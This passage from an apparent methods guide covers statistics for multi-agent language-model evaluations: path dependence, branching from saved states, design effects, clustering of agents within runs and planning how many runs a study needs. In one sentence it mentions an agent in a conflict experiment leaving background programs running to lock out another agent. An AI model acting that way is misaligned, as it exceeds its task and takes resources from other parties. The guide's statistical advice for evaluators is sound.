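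Unpredictability and error are separate matters. All eight worlds could shift toward the same unappealing song, and U would then stay low. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also measured how far each world departed from independent judgment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ_i p(i) log(p(i) / q(i)),

where p(i) is the song's share in the influence world and q(i) its share in the independent one. Averaged over the models, D was about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

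The comparison with people is less clear for unpredictability. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. Non-reasoning models were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people in both conditions. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to show a smaller increase in unpredictability over the independent world (rank correlation about −0.7), so newer models may be steadier on a task this simple.

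People also corrected themselves more than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, the songs chosen in the second half matched independent taste better than those in the first half. Under weak influence, the average rank correlation with independent taste rose from 0.63 to 0.77. For the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Each world ended after 720 agents, so a later recovery is still possible.

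These results do not isolate the difference between people and models, because the two did different tasks. People heard songs by real bands, chose how many to sample and decided which to download, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also favoured songs near the top of a list, even when the order was random, which most models hardly did. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have come from a habit of starting at the top. Comparisons between worlds of the same model avoid these problems and are better evidence for path dependence.

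### A simulated market for AI models

Songs compete only through counts, but agents in longer simulations also make plans, which chance events can interrupt. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for AI models over 40 months. Language models made the monthly decisions of six fictional AI companies, a regulator and four types of funder, while customers followed fixed rules. High benchmark scores attracted customers and funding, and the funding paid for research that raised scores. Safety incidents occurred at random, and 7% of them were critical.

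The paper tracks one company, Orion Labs, across 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Orion's final market share ranged from 0.07 to 0.81 (another appendix gives the upper end as about 0.74), and it finished as market leader in 37 runs. The wide range suggests that events during the run mattered a great deal, but Orion's starting position seems to have mattered too, since six equally placed companies would each lead in about eight runs.

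Dave and colleagues attribute much of the spread to the timing of the first critical incident:

| First critical incident | Runs | Highest share reached | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 7 | 5 | Below 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Month 20 or later | 8 | 0.61 to 0.77 | 0.32 to 0.73 |
| None | 7 | Not given | 0.39 to 0.74 |

In the five runs with an incident in month 7, the incident hit the company before it had built a large share, and the company never finished above 0.44. This is consistent with path dependence, but the evidence is thin. All five runs use the same random seed, so they share one history of early incidents. The 50 runs contain only ten such histories, and the 20 runs in the table come from four seeds. The researchers say that the numbers describe these runs and are not estimates of frequencies.

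The 50 runs also mix five conditions that differ in how much of the benchmarks stays private, so some of the spread may come from these settings. Timing matters in the simulation, but it does not determine the result by itself. The run that ended at 0.81 belongs to none of the three groups in the table, so its first critical incident must have come before month 20, and the company still did better than in any run without a critical incident.

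### Branching from a saved state

A more direct test is to run the configuration several times up to time t, save the complete state of each run, and continue several branches from each saved state with fresh randomness. If branches from the same state end alike but branches from different states don't, the first t steps have largely settled the outcome. The intraclass correlation, with branches grouped by saved state, measures this. It estimates S(t) because the variance between groups is the variance of E[Y | H_t]. For the Pólya urn, it would be 0.33 after one draw and 0.83 after ten.

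With k branches from each saved state, the usual estimate is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W),

where W is the average variance within groups and B is k times the variance of the group averages. Suppose the evaluator saves six runs of the job queue at round 2 and again at round 10, continues four branches from each state, and counts how many collapse.

| Saved at | Collapses among the four branches of each run | ICC |
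|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 | −0.06 |
| Round 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | 0.78 |

In both rows, 5 of the 24 branches collapse, so the collapse rate alone would show no difference. At round 2, the collapses are scattered over four of the six runs, and the slightly negative ICC estimate counts as zero. By round 10, one run is bound to collapse and most of the others are safe. For comparison, if the rounds contributed equally and independently to the outcome, the ICC at round 10 would be about 0.20.

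The estimate of 0.78 depends heavily on the sixth run, and without it the ICC would be exactly 0. More branches from the same six states would not solve this, so an evaluator with a limited budget should usually save more runs before adding branches to each. If the outcome is the total number of finished jobs, the jobs a run has finished by round 10 count toward all its branches and raise the ICC even without any feedback. Counting only the jobs finished after round 10 avoids that.

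Branching can also separate path dependence from hidden differences at the start, which finished runs cannot always do. The number of red draws from the urn follows the beta-binomial distribution of the previous section with κ = 2. An experimenter could produce the same sequences, with the same probabilities, by choosing a coin's bias at random and then flipping it independently, so nobody could tell the two processes apart from any number of finished sequences. But branches started just before the first flip would share the coin's bias and end with nearly the same share of heads, while branches started before the urn's first draw would end with shares of red spread across the whole range. In the job queue, such a hidden bias might be a random priority that the program assigns to each agent at the start.

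The test works only if the saved state contains everything that can influence the rest of the run:

- Each agent's full context, including its notes, its memory and any earlier reasoning that it will see again.
- The environment, including files, accounts, permissions, waiting jobs, programs still running and messages on their way.
- The clock and any events scheduled for later.
- The model versions, prompts and settings.
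- The state of the random-number generators, if the evaluator also wants exact replays.

If the program leaves out an agent's notes, the branches lose some of what distinguished their parent run, and the ICC usually comes out too low. If it restores the old random numbers and keeps using them, branches of the same run share later chance events, and the ICC comes out too high. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, a full snapshot would have had to cover four virtual machines at the same instant, including any background programs one agent had left running to lock out another.

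Simulations with simpler environments can use a record of actions instead of a snapshot. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for social simulations that stores every agent's action at every step. To branch at step t, the program rebuilds the population and starting environment from the original files and seed, then applies the recorded actions up to step t − 1. This saves money because it doesn't call a language model. The program also refills each agent's memory from the record, by default with the agent's last eight actions. The agents then make new decisions. This method reproduces the old state exactly as long as the environment changes only through recorded actions and scheduled events. It would fail to do so if an agent read a live web page.

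Zhang and colleagues use branches to study interventions. In their example, they split an eight-step simulation of opinions after step 4 and add a media campaign to one branch at step 5. Because the two branches share a history, they attribute any later difference to the campaign alone. This conclusion is too strong when agents sample their answers, since two branches without a campaign would also drift apart. Separating the campaign's effect from this drift requires several branches with the campaign and several without it. The test for path dependence uses the spread among the branches without the campaign.

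### Simulations whose runs converge

Feedback between agents does not always make early events decisive. In a simulation of Chicago housing built with the same framework, the runs stayed close together. The simulation started from the 2010 census, moved 15% of households at random, and then let 19,235 simulated households decide over 15 steps whether to stay or move. The experimenters ran it with five seeds, each of which moved different households at the start.

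The dissimilarity index measures segregation as the share of one group that would have to move for every district to have the same mix. For Black and White residents, the index rose from 0.716 to 0.782 on average, toward the census value of 0.835. The 95% interval around the final average was ±0.005, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.004 between runs. The standard deviation was about 0.006 at the start, so the random differences between the five starting points did not grow.

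The design made this result more likely. To prevent runaway sorting, the experimenters limited how many households could move, how many could enter one district, and how concentrated groups could become. When they removed the mobility limits in a smaller version of the model, segregation rose above the census values. All five runs also started close to the same pattern, because 85% of the households began where the census had found them. A stronger test would start from a thoroughly mixed city, or from several very different ones.

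Zhang and colleagues also had language models play the agents in ten classic simulations that normally follow simple rules. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the average rule-based run, separate rule-based runs scored 0.911 and the three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900, so most outcomes were fairly repeatable. The lowest scores, including the rule-based version's own lowest, came from a simulation of opinions in which agents move toward views close to their own. One of its outcome measures is the number of opinion groups left at the end, which a small disturbance can change by a whole group.

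Whether runs converge can therefore depend on what the evaluator measures. In a simulated city with no initial pattern, every run may reach the same level of segregation, while which group lives in which district varies by chance. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the song experiment is similar, since two worlds can have the same level of inequality but entirely different hits. An evaluator who recorded only inequality would see stable runs and miss the path dependence in which song wins.

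Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, review language-model simulations of society and argue that interaction can either amplify the errors of individual agents or shrink the differences between them. They ask that even exploratory simulations show the same qualitative patterns across seeds. For a path-dependent process, that pattern would be the range of outcomes and how often each occurs. Requiring the same winner every time would reject a simulation that correctly models an unpredictable market. Agreement across seeds can also be misleading. Taillandier and colleagues warn that language-model agents may converge toward an "average persona", and a group of such agents could give the same result in every run even where more varied agents would not.

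## Why agents in the same run are not independent observations

Suppose an evaluator runs a test ten times with 50 agents in each run and scores every agent. Treating the scores as 500 independent observations will usually make the standard error too small, because the same events, such as the collapse of a job queue, affect all the agents in a run.

The *unit of analysis* is whatever counts as one independent observation. To identify it, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends looking for the level at which the experiment draws new conditions. His example is a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run. All the packets share one network layout and one seed, so they are a million observations of one unit. *Pseudoreplication* is the error of counting such correlated observations as independent.

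Treating related observations as independent, known as pseudoreplication, is common even in fields with a long experimental tradition. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found the error in 12% of the papers in one issue of Nature Neuroscience and suspected cases in another 36%. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring. Siblings share a treated parent much as agents share a run. Of these studies, 22% replicated the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to judge.

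### The design effect

Suppose each of R independent runs has m agents, each agent's score has variance σ², and any two agents in the same run have correlation ρ. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated estimates, a run's average has variance σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m]. Averaging over the runs divides this by R, and rearranging gives

Var = σ² / (mR) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that mR independent agents would give. The bracketed term is the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, with runs as the groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and notes that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

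Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With ten runs of 50 agents and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 500 agents therefore provide as much information about the average as about 32 independent agents (500 / 15.7). The correct confidence interval is about four times as wide as one that treats the agents as 500 independent observations.

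As m grows, the effective sample size approaches R/ρ, which is 33 in this example. Additional agents can never raise it further, but additional runs can:

| Runs | Agents per run | Agents in total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 23 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 32 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 |

Even a tiny correlation matters when runs are large. With 1,000 agents per run and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is about 11. The effective sample size also describes only variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using it in a binomial formula gives a rough answer, and recommends the beta-binomial model for success-or-failure outcomes.

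### Where the correlation comes from

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, describe a simple model of correlation within groups. Agent i in run g deviates from the overall mean by

u_gi = λε_g + ε_gi,

where ε_g is a shock with variance 1 that hits the whole run and ε_gi is a separate shock to each agent with variance ω². The correlation between two agents in the same run is then λ² / (λ² + ω²). In a multi-agent test, the shared shock might be an early overload or a persuasive message on a forum. Copies of one model are likely to react to it in the same way, which makes λ large, and to differ little otherwise, which makes ω small. Both raise ρ.

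Copies of the same model can make very similar choices. Anthropic observed this in an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together. Thirty agents based on the same model came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Those 18 agents form 153 of the 435 possible pairs, so at least 35% of pairs chose the same name, though they could have picked almost any.

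This does not give a value for ρ, which depends on whether agents in the same run resemble each other more than agents in different runs do. If 60% of agents picked that name in every run, ρ would be about 0, because knowing one agent's choice would not help predict the choices of others in its run. If all agents picked it in six runs out of ten and none did in the other four, ρ would be 1. Data from a single run cannot distinguish these cases. Another of Anthropic's examples resembles the first case. In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. But if a study covers runs of many different models to draw conclusions about models in general, a habit like this becomes a shock shared by every agent in a run, and ρ can be high.

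Measured values are scarce. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of a model in each run and gave them private briefs on how to divide a budget. In one condition the agents talked for 30 rounds, and in another they never interacted. Before and after, each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The outcome was how far each agent's answers moved, summed over five traits.

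In the two budget scenarios, answers moved 0.92 and 0.91 points more with interaction than without, but the correlation within runs was small. The four estimates ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. The largest, which came from agents who never interacted, gave a design effect of 1.9, so 40 agents count as about 21 independent ones. With interaction, the estimates were −0.079 and 0.034. Each of the four rests on only five or eight runs and has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.09 if the true correlation is zero, so all are compatible with no correlation.

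These results therefore support the title's claim less well than Zheng and colleagues suggest. Interaction clearly changed the agents' average answers, but a change that is the same in every run does not make agents within a run correlated. The estimate may also understate the correlation between agents that talked to each other, because the interacting agents were split into two separate groups of four and the estimate includes pairs from different groups, who could not influence each other. An evaluator can't rely on these low values elsewhere. At ρ = 0.1, which these data do not rule out, 50 agents per run would have a design effect of 5.9.

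### Analysing runs instead of agents

The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as the average score of its agents, and calculate the mean, standard deviation and t interval from those numbers. For example, in one scenario, the run averages published by Zheng and colleagues have a mean of 1.68 and a standard deviation of 0.22 across the eight runs with interaction, and a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.33 across the five without. The difference is 0.92, with a standard error of √(0.22²/8 + 0.33²/5), or 0.17. A t interval that allows for unequal variances runs from 0.52 to 1.32.

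The original analysis treated agents as the observations and gave a p-value below 0.0000001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect.) A later analysis used an exact permutation test on the run averages, which calculates how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five. Only the actual division gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. With three runs against three, there are only 20 divisions, and a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10 however large the effect.

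Run averages remain usable with very few runs, but their confidence intervals become wide. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* used three runs per condition. A 95% t interval from three runs extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side of the mean. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran its simulation of an online forum 30 times, and with that many runs the interval extends 0.37 standard deviations to each side.

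A second remedy is to *bootstrap* whole runs:

1. Draw runs at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original study. Keep all the agents of each drawn run together.
2. Recalculate the result from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This also works for medians, ratios and other quantities that lack a simple formula for the standard error. The usual mistake is to draw individual agents, which treats them as independent. With few runs, the interval is too narrow even when the evaluator draws whole runs. If run results are roughly bell-shaped, the interval for their average is about 9% narrower than the t interval with 20 runs, 18% with ten and 37% with five. In the scenario above, Zheng and colleagues' bootstrap interval runs from 0.62 to 1.21, about a quarter narrower than the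 t interval from the same 13 averages. Krishnamachari prefers the t interval below about eight runs.

*Cluster-robust standard errors* keep the agents' individual scores in the analysis but allow any pattern of correlation within a run. For a simple average over n agents,

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ_runs [Σ_agents (score − mean)]².

The inner sum adds the deviations within a run before squaring, so the square is large when all agents in a run deviate in the same direction and small when their deviations cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the method for benchmark questions that come in related groups, and describes it as a sliding scale between counting each group as one observation and counting every question separately.

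The method is useful in regressions that include characteristics of individual agents, but it needs many runs. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that with few runs the standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes by a lot. They recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap* for most regressions. It fits the model as if there were no effect, then repeatedly flips the signs of the residuals at random, using the same sign for all agents in a run. It counts how often this produces a result as extreme as the real one. This test also becomes coarse with very few runs, because there are few possible sign patterns.

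A *mixed model* gives each run its own random deviation from the overall mean and estimates the variance between runs and between agents separately. It can represent several levels at once, such as agents within runs and runs within scenarios. However, a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of the variance between them. According to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, mixed models can produce too many false positives with fewer than about 30 groups. Corrections exist but reduce power, while an analysis of one summary per group needs no correction. The planners of a blood transfusion trial chose such summaries because they had only six groups of patients (*Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*). An evaluator with fewer than 20 runs should usually analyze one summary per run.

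### When pairings share a model

In a round-robin, every model plays every other model. Six models make 15 pairings, and each pairing shares a model with eight of the others. If model A is unusually cooperative, all five of its pairings may have high scores for that one reason.

Grouping repeated runs of the same pairing does not solve this, because A against B and A against C are still correlated. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, studied the same problem in political science, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with many others. In their simulations, part of each result came from the two members of a pair:

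Y_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

where a_i and a_j are the members' own contributions and e_ij is noise that changes from run to run. With N models and T runs of each pairing, the average over all pairings has variance

4σ_a² / N + σ_e² / (T × N(N − 1)/2).

If both variances are 1, six models with ten runs per pairing give a standard error of 0.82. Treating the 150 runs as independent gives 0.14, nearly six times too small. More runs shrink only the second term, which is already tiny.

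Aronow and colleagues' estimator accounts for the correlation between every two pairings that share a member. In their simulations it became reliable at around 50 to 100 members, but few evaluations include that many models. With six models, the evaluator can repeat the analysis leaving out one at a time to see whether the result depends on any one model. The evaluator can instead limit the conclusion to those six models. Their own contributions then count as constants, and the first term disappears.

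### Conclusions about a seventh model

A factor is *fixed* if the conclusion covers only the levels the evaluator tested, and *random* if those levels represent a larger population. Suppose an evaluator runs a test 20 times on each of six models, with only one model in each run. The standard deviation is 12 points between runs of the same model and 10 points between the models' true averages.

The average of these six models has a standard error of 12 / √120, or 1.1 points, and a 95% interval of about ±2 points. If the six are a sample from a larger population of models, the standard error of the population average is √(10²/6 + 12²/120), or 4.2 points, and the 95% interval is about ±11 points. A prediction for one untested model has a 95% interval of about ±28 points, because that model will also deviate from the population average. As with a small set of scenarios, more runs of the same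 six models would hardly narrow the last two intervals.

Whether repeated measurements count as independent depends on what the conclusion is about. In biology, Lazic and colleagues described an experiment in which each mouse receives each of two treatments twice, and counted the four measurements per mouse as independent. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* objects that measurements from the same mouse share its genes, age and surroundings, and that ignoring this can produce false positives if the experiment is about mice in general. Likewise, 20 runs of one model are 20 observations of that model but only one observation of models in general.

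Even the wider intervals assume that the six models are a random sample, which is rarely true. Evaluators choose models that are popular, affordable or made by their own company. All six models in Anthropic's conflict experiment were Claude models, and their behaviour differed so much that even another Claude model's behaviour would have been hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues repeated their comparison with five more models and found a positive average effect in all five. If positive and negative effects were equally likely, the chance of five positive results would be 1 in 32. This is some evidence that the effect extends to other models, but every run used copies of a single model, so the results don't show what happens in groups of different models.

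### When one agent's treatment affects another

In statistics, *interference* occurs when the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. Suppose the evaluator writes a new prompt telling agents in the five-agent job queue to wait longer before resending a request. The table shows invented averages for three kinds of run.

| Agents with the new prompt | Jobs per agent, old prompt | Jobs per agent, new prompt | Total jobs |
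|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | – | 350 |
| Two of five | 90 | 70 | 410 |
| All five | – | 90 | 450 |

When every agent has the new prompt, each finishes 20 more jobs than when no agent has it. But in the mixed runs, agents with the new prompt finish 20 fewer jobs than the others, which makes the prompt look harmful. The agents with the old prompt do well in those runs only because the agents with the new prompt are patient and leave them room in the queue.

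A similar problem arises in markets. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market in which agents bid for work, and reported that agents with a prompt encouraging strategic reasoning won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. Market shares add up to 100%, so the average share could not rise if every agent adopted that prompt. The result shows an advantage over competitors, but does not show whether the market would work better.

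To measure a treatment's effect on a whole group of agents, the evaluator has to assign the treatment to whole runs at random. Medical researchers also randomise groups of patients instead of individuals, and *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* lists contamination between treatment groups among the reasons. The sample size is then the number of runs, and MacKinnon and colleagues advise never to group the data more finely than the level at which the experimenter assigned the treatment. The runs must also be independent of each other. If all runs with the old prompt take place on one day and all those with the new prompt on the next, a slow server on one of those days can look like an effect of the prompt. Krishnamachari recommends shuffling the order of the runs.

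Mixed runs are still the right design for measuring other effects, such as how much one user gains by adopting a prompt that nobody else uses. The result holds only when the same share of users has adopted the prompt.

### Questions about agents within a run

Reducing 50 agents to one average discards information, and someone could fairly object that this information is useful. It is, when the question compares agents within the same run. An evaluator might ask, for example, whether agents whose requests the queue reads early finish more jobs than those whose requests it reads late. An overload that hurts both groups equally cancels out of the difference between them. If half of the m agents in each run belong to each group, the average difference over R runs has variance

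4σ²(1 − ρ) / (mR).

Correlation now makes the estimate more precise. With ten runs of 50 agents and ρ = 0.3, the 500 agents make this comparison as precise as 500 / 0.7, or 714, independent agents would. For the overall average, they give only as much precision as 32 independent agents.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, shows that grouping can make comparisons either less or more precise. It collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt, with a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. For comparisons between groups of prompts, these are equivalent to only 407 independent answers. But every model answered every prompt, so the grouping made comparisons between models more precise, and dividing the sample size by the design effect would have understated their precision.

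The gain depends on the characteristic varying within runs, preferably by random assignment, as when the program draws the reading order. It also depends on events in the run affecting both groups about equally. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a version of the shared-shock model in which λ differs between members of a group, and there the shock no longer cancels. In the job queue, reading order may matter a great deal in a run that nearly overloads and hardly at all in a quiet one. The evaluator can allow for this by calculating the difference between early and late agents in each run and treating the ten differences as the observations.

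## How many runs a conclusion needs

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the question. With ten runs of each model, an evaluator would probably miss a 100-job difference in the invented job queue, would almost certainly detect a 300-job difference, and would probably not see an outcome that occurs in one run out of a hundred. In the formulas below, n is the number of independent runs, regardless of how many agents each run contains. The evaluator chooses n before seeing any results, because stopping early when the results look clear requires different rules.

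### Comparing two averages

Suppose two configurations have true means that differ by δ, and results in both have standard deviation σ. With n runs of each, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a significant difference when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around δ from study to study, and in 80% of studies it lands no lower than 0.84 standard errors below δ. A study therefore has 80% power when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

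n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ².

For the job queue, σ is 116 jobs, so detecting a difference of 100 jobs takes 22 runs per model, or 23 because the evaluator must estimate σ from the same data. Detecting a difference of 50 jobs takes about four times as many. For 95% power, 1.64 replaces 0.84, and n grows by two thirds.

Rearranging the formula gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Here it is 2.8σ√(2/n), or about 150 jobs with ten runs of each model.

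Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to plan repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified. For a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the middle of the range they measured, they recommend 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference (the formula gives 8.8) and 36 to detect a 1-point difference (the formula gives 35.3).

However, each "run" in that study averages 500 tasks, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts per agent. A run of the job queue produces only one result. To detect a difference of 2% of the mean, or 7 jobs, the evaluator would need about 4,300 runs per model, so a multi-agent test planned with nine runs would be badly underpowered.

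The formula also underestimates the number of runs needed when n is very small, because it assumes σ is known. For a 5-point difference, Bjarnason and colleagues' table gives two runs per agent. If the evaluator has to estimate σ from those four runs, the power is only about 45%. A third run per agent raises the power to 86%.

When two agents compete in the same run, the evaluator can calculate the difference between them in each run and analyse those differences. If their standard deviation is σ_d, the factor 2 disappears:

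n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ_d² / δ² ≈ 7.8 σ_d² / δ².

In the simulated job market of Chiu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B won 15.0% of the market and GPT-5 won 14.2%. These are averages over ten runs, and the table reporting them gives no intervals. Ten runs could reliably detect this 0.8-point gap only if the difference between the two shares had a standard deviation of 0.8 points or less across runs. Llama 4 Maverick won 3.7%, and ten runs could reliably detect its gap from GPT-OSS-120B even if the standard deviation of their difference were 11 points.

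Showing that two configurations are equal is a separate question, and a non-significant difference does not answer it. The evaluator has to choose a margin Δ that is small enough to ignore, and then show that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within ±Δ. If the true means are equal, 80% power requires

n = 2(1.64 + 1.28)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 17.1 σ² / Δ².

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compared 30 simulated months of an online forum with 30 real months and found that the 99% confidence intervals for the number of users overlapped. In the ten real months used for calibration, the forum averaged 576 users, with a standard deviation of 111. If the simulated months vary as much, the intervals would reliably separate only if the true averages differed by at least about 136 users, almost a quarter of the forum's average. Overlap is therefore weak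 evidence that the simulation has the right number of users. Showing agreement to within 10% would take about 64 simulated and 64 real months.

### Comparing two rates

For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p). The formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling a collapse rate of 20% from one of 40% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 runs per configuration. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, requires about 90. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200 runs per configuration, and telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,100.

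Because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, n is never more than 3.92 / (p₁ − p₂)². The evaluator can plan for the worst case without a pilot study by using 98 runs per configuration to detect a 20-point difference and 392 to detect a 10-point difference.

Some evaluators only want to measure one rate. To estimate it to within ±h with 95% confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

Estimating a rate near 20% with a 5-point margin of error takes 246 runs. The 120 runs per model in Anthropic's conflict experiment give a margin of about 2.5 points for a model that makes peace 98% of the time, but about 9 points for a model whose runs end by force 60% of the time.

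### Outcomes that rarely or never occur

If an outcome occurs with probability p in each run, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the evaluator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs, that is 59 runs. For 1% it is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995.

A single occurrence is weak evidence of how common an outcome is. One occurrence in 59 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%. Detecting a change in a rare outcome's rate takes far more runs than observing the outcome once. An outcome with a 2% rate has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 149 runs, but showing that a safeguard halves that rate would take about 2,300 runs with the safeguard and as many without it.

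The same equation gives an upper bound on the event rate when no events have occurred. The bound is the highest rate p at which n runs would still produce no events at least 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*. After 59 runs without a collapse, the upper bound is about 5%. After ten, the rule gives 30% but the exact answer is 26%, so the exact formula is better for small n.

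This bound is one-sided, because zero events provide no lower limit other than zero. An outcome that never occurred in 120 runs could still have a rate of 2.5%. At that rate, a company that ran a similar group of agents 10,000 times a day would see it about 250 times a day.

### Measuring how much results vary

An evaluator may want to know the standard deviation itself, either because an erratic system is a problem in its own right or because σ appears in the planning formulas. If results follow a bell curve and s is the standard deviation of n runs, the 95% interval for σ runs from

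s√((n − 1) / χ²_high) to s√((n − 1) / χ²_low),

where χ²_high and χ²_low are the 97.5% and 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs they are 11.14 and 0.484, so σ can be anywhere between 0.6 and 2.9 times s. Narrowing this to about 20% either way takes around 50 runs. With five runs of each configuration, one standard deviation has to be at least 3.1 times the other before a test would call them different.

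This matters for planning because n is proportional to σ². Suppose a pilot of five queue runs gives s = 116, which implies that detecting a 100-job difference takes 22 runs per model. The number actually needed could be from 8 to about 175.

A small pilot is even less reliable here because the queue's results do not follow a bell curve. If 20% of runs collapse, 33% of five-run pilots (0.8⁵) will contain no collapse. The runs that don't collapse have a standard deviation of only 27 jobs, for which the formula gives a requirement of just two runs per model. When an outcome has a rare failure state, planning from an assumed failure rate is safer than planning from the standard deviation of a few runs.

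### What five runs per arm can show

Studies often run each configuration, or *arm*, five times. Suppose the queue collapses in none of five runs with model A and in four of five runs with model B. Given four collapses in total, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten runs collapse. In five of these, all four collapses are in model B's runs, and in another five, they are all in model A's. The p-value is therefore 10/210, or 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If model B's queue had collapsed in three runs instead of four, the p-value would be 0.17.

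Even the significant result leaves the size of the difference very uncertain. The 95% interval for the collapse rate is 0% to 52% for model A and 28% to 99% for model B.

The next table shows how often five runs per arm would produce a significant result for different true rates.

| True rate, first arm | True rate, second arm | Studies with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3% |
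| 20% | 60% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 38% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 91% |

If the first configuration collapses in 20% of runs, five runs per arm can't give 80% power, even if the second configuration always collapses. Part of the reason is that Fisher's test is conservative with so few runs, producing a false alarm in at most about 2% of such studies when the evaluator is willing to accept 5%. Less conservative tests exist, but they can't make up for having so few runs.

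Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With five runs per arm, a result is significant only if the observed rates differ by at least 80 percentage points. If the true rates are 20% and 60%, most studies will find no significant difference, and those that find one will report at least twice the true difference of 40 points.

### Planning by simulation

The formulas cover two arms with one source of variation. Many evaluations combine several models, scenarios and treatments in one analysis, and there it is often easier to simulate the whole study. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, did this for a study of how far one agent can change another agent's decisions. They paired six models in the first role with three in the second, which makes 18 pairs, and planned for three treatments and four environments. Two of the environments had several scenarios.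 Their power analysis had four steps:

1. Estimate the variation from a pilot in one environment. The second agent approved 4.8% of requests without treatment. The standard deviation of this rate was about 5 points between scenarios and 7 to 9 points between model pairs. The researchers increased these estimates by half, in case the other environments varied more.
2. Generate artificial yes/no results with this variation and an assumed treatment effect.
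3. Analyse them with the same regression and significance threshold as the real study.
4. Repeat this for different effects, and find the smallest one that is significant in at least 80% of the simulated studies.

For every pair in every scenario, the researchers planned 100 runs with each of the three treatments and 100 runs without treatment. Comparing all three treatments against the same untreated runs reduced the total for the four environments from 75,600 runs to 50,400. For analyses that would use only runs in which the agents had followed their instructions, the researchers assumed that 40 runs per arm would remain.

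| Effect of one treatment on | Total runs | Minimum detectable effect | Runs left after exclusions | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one scenario | 200 | 24–25 points | 80 | None below 40 points |
| One pair, three scenarios | 600 | 13–14 points | 240 | 22 points |
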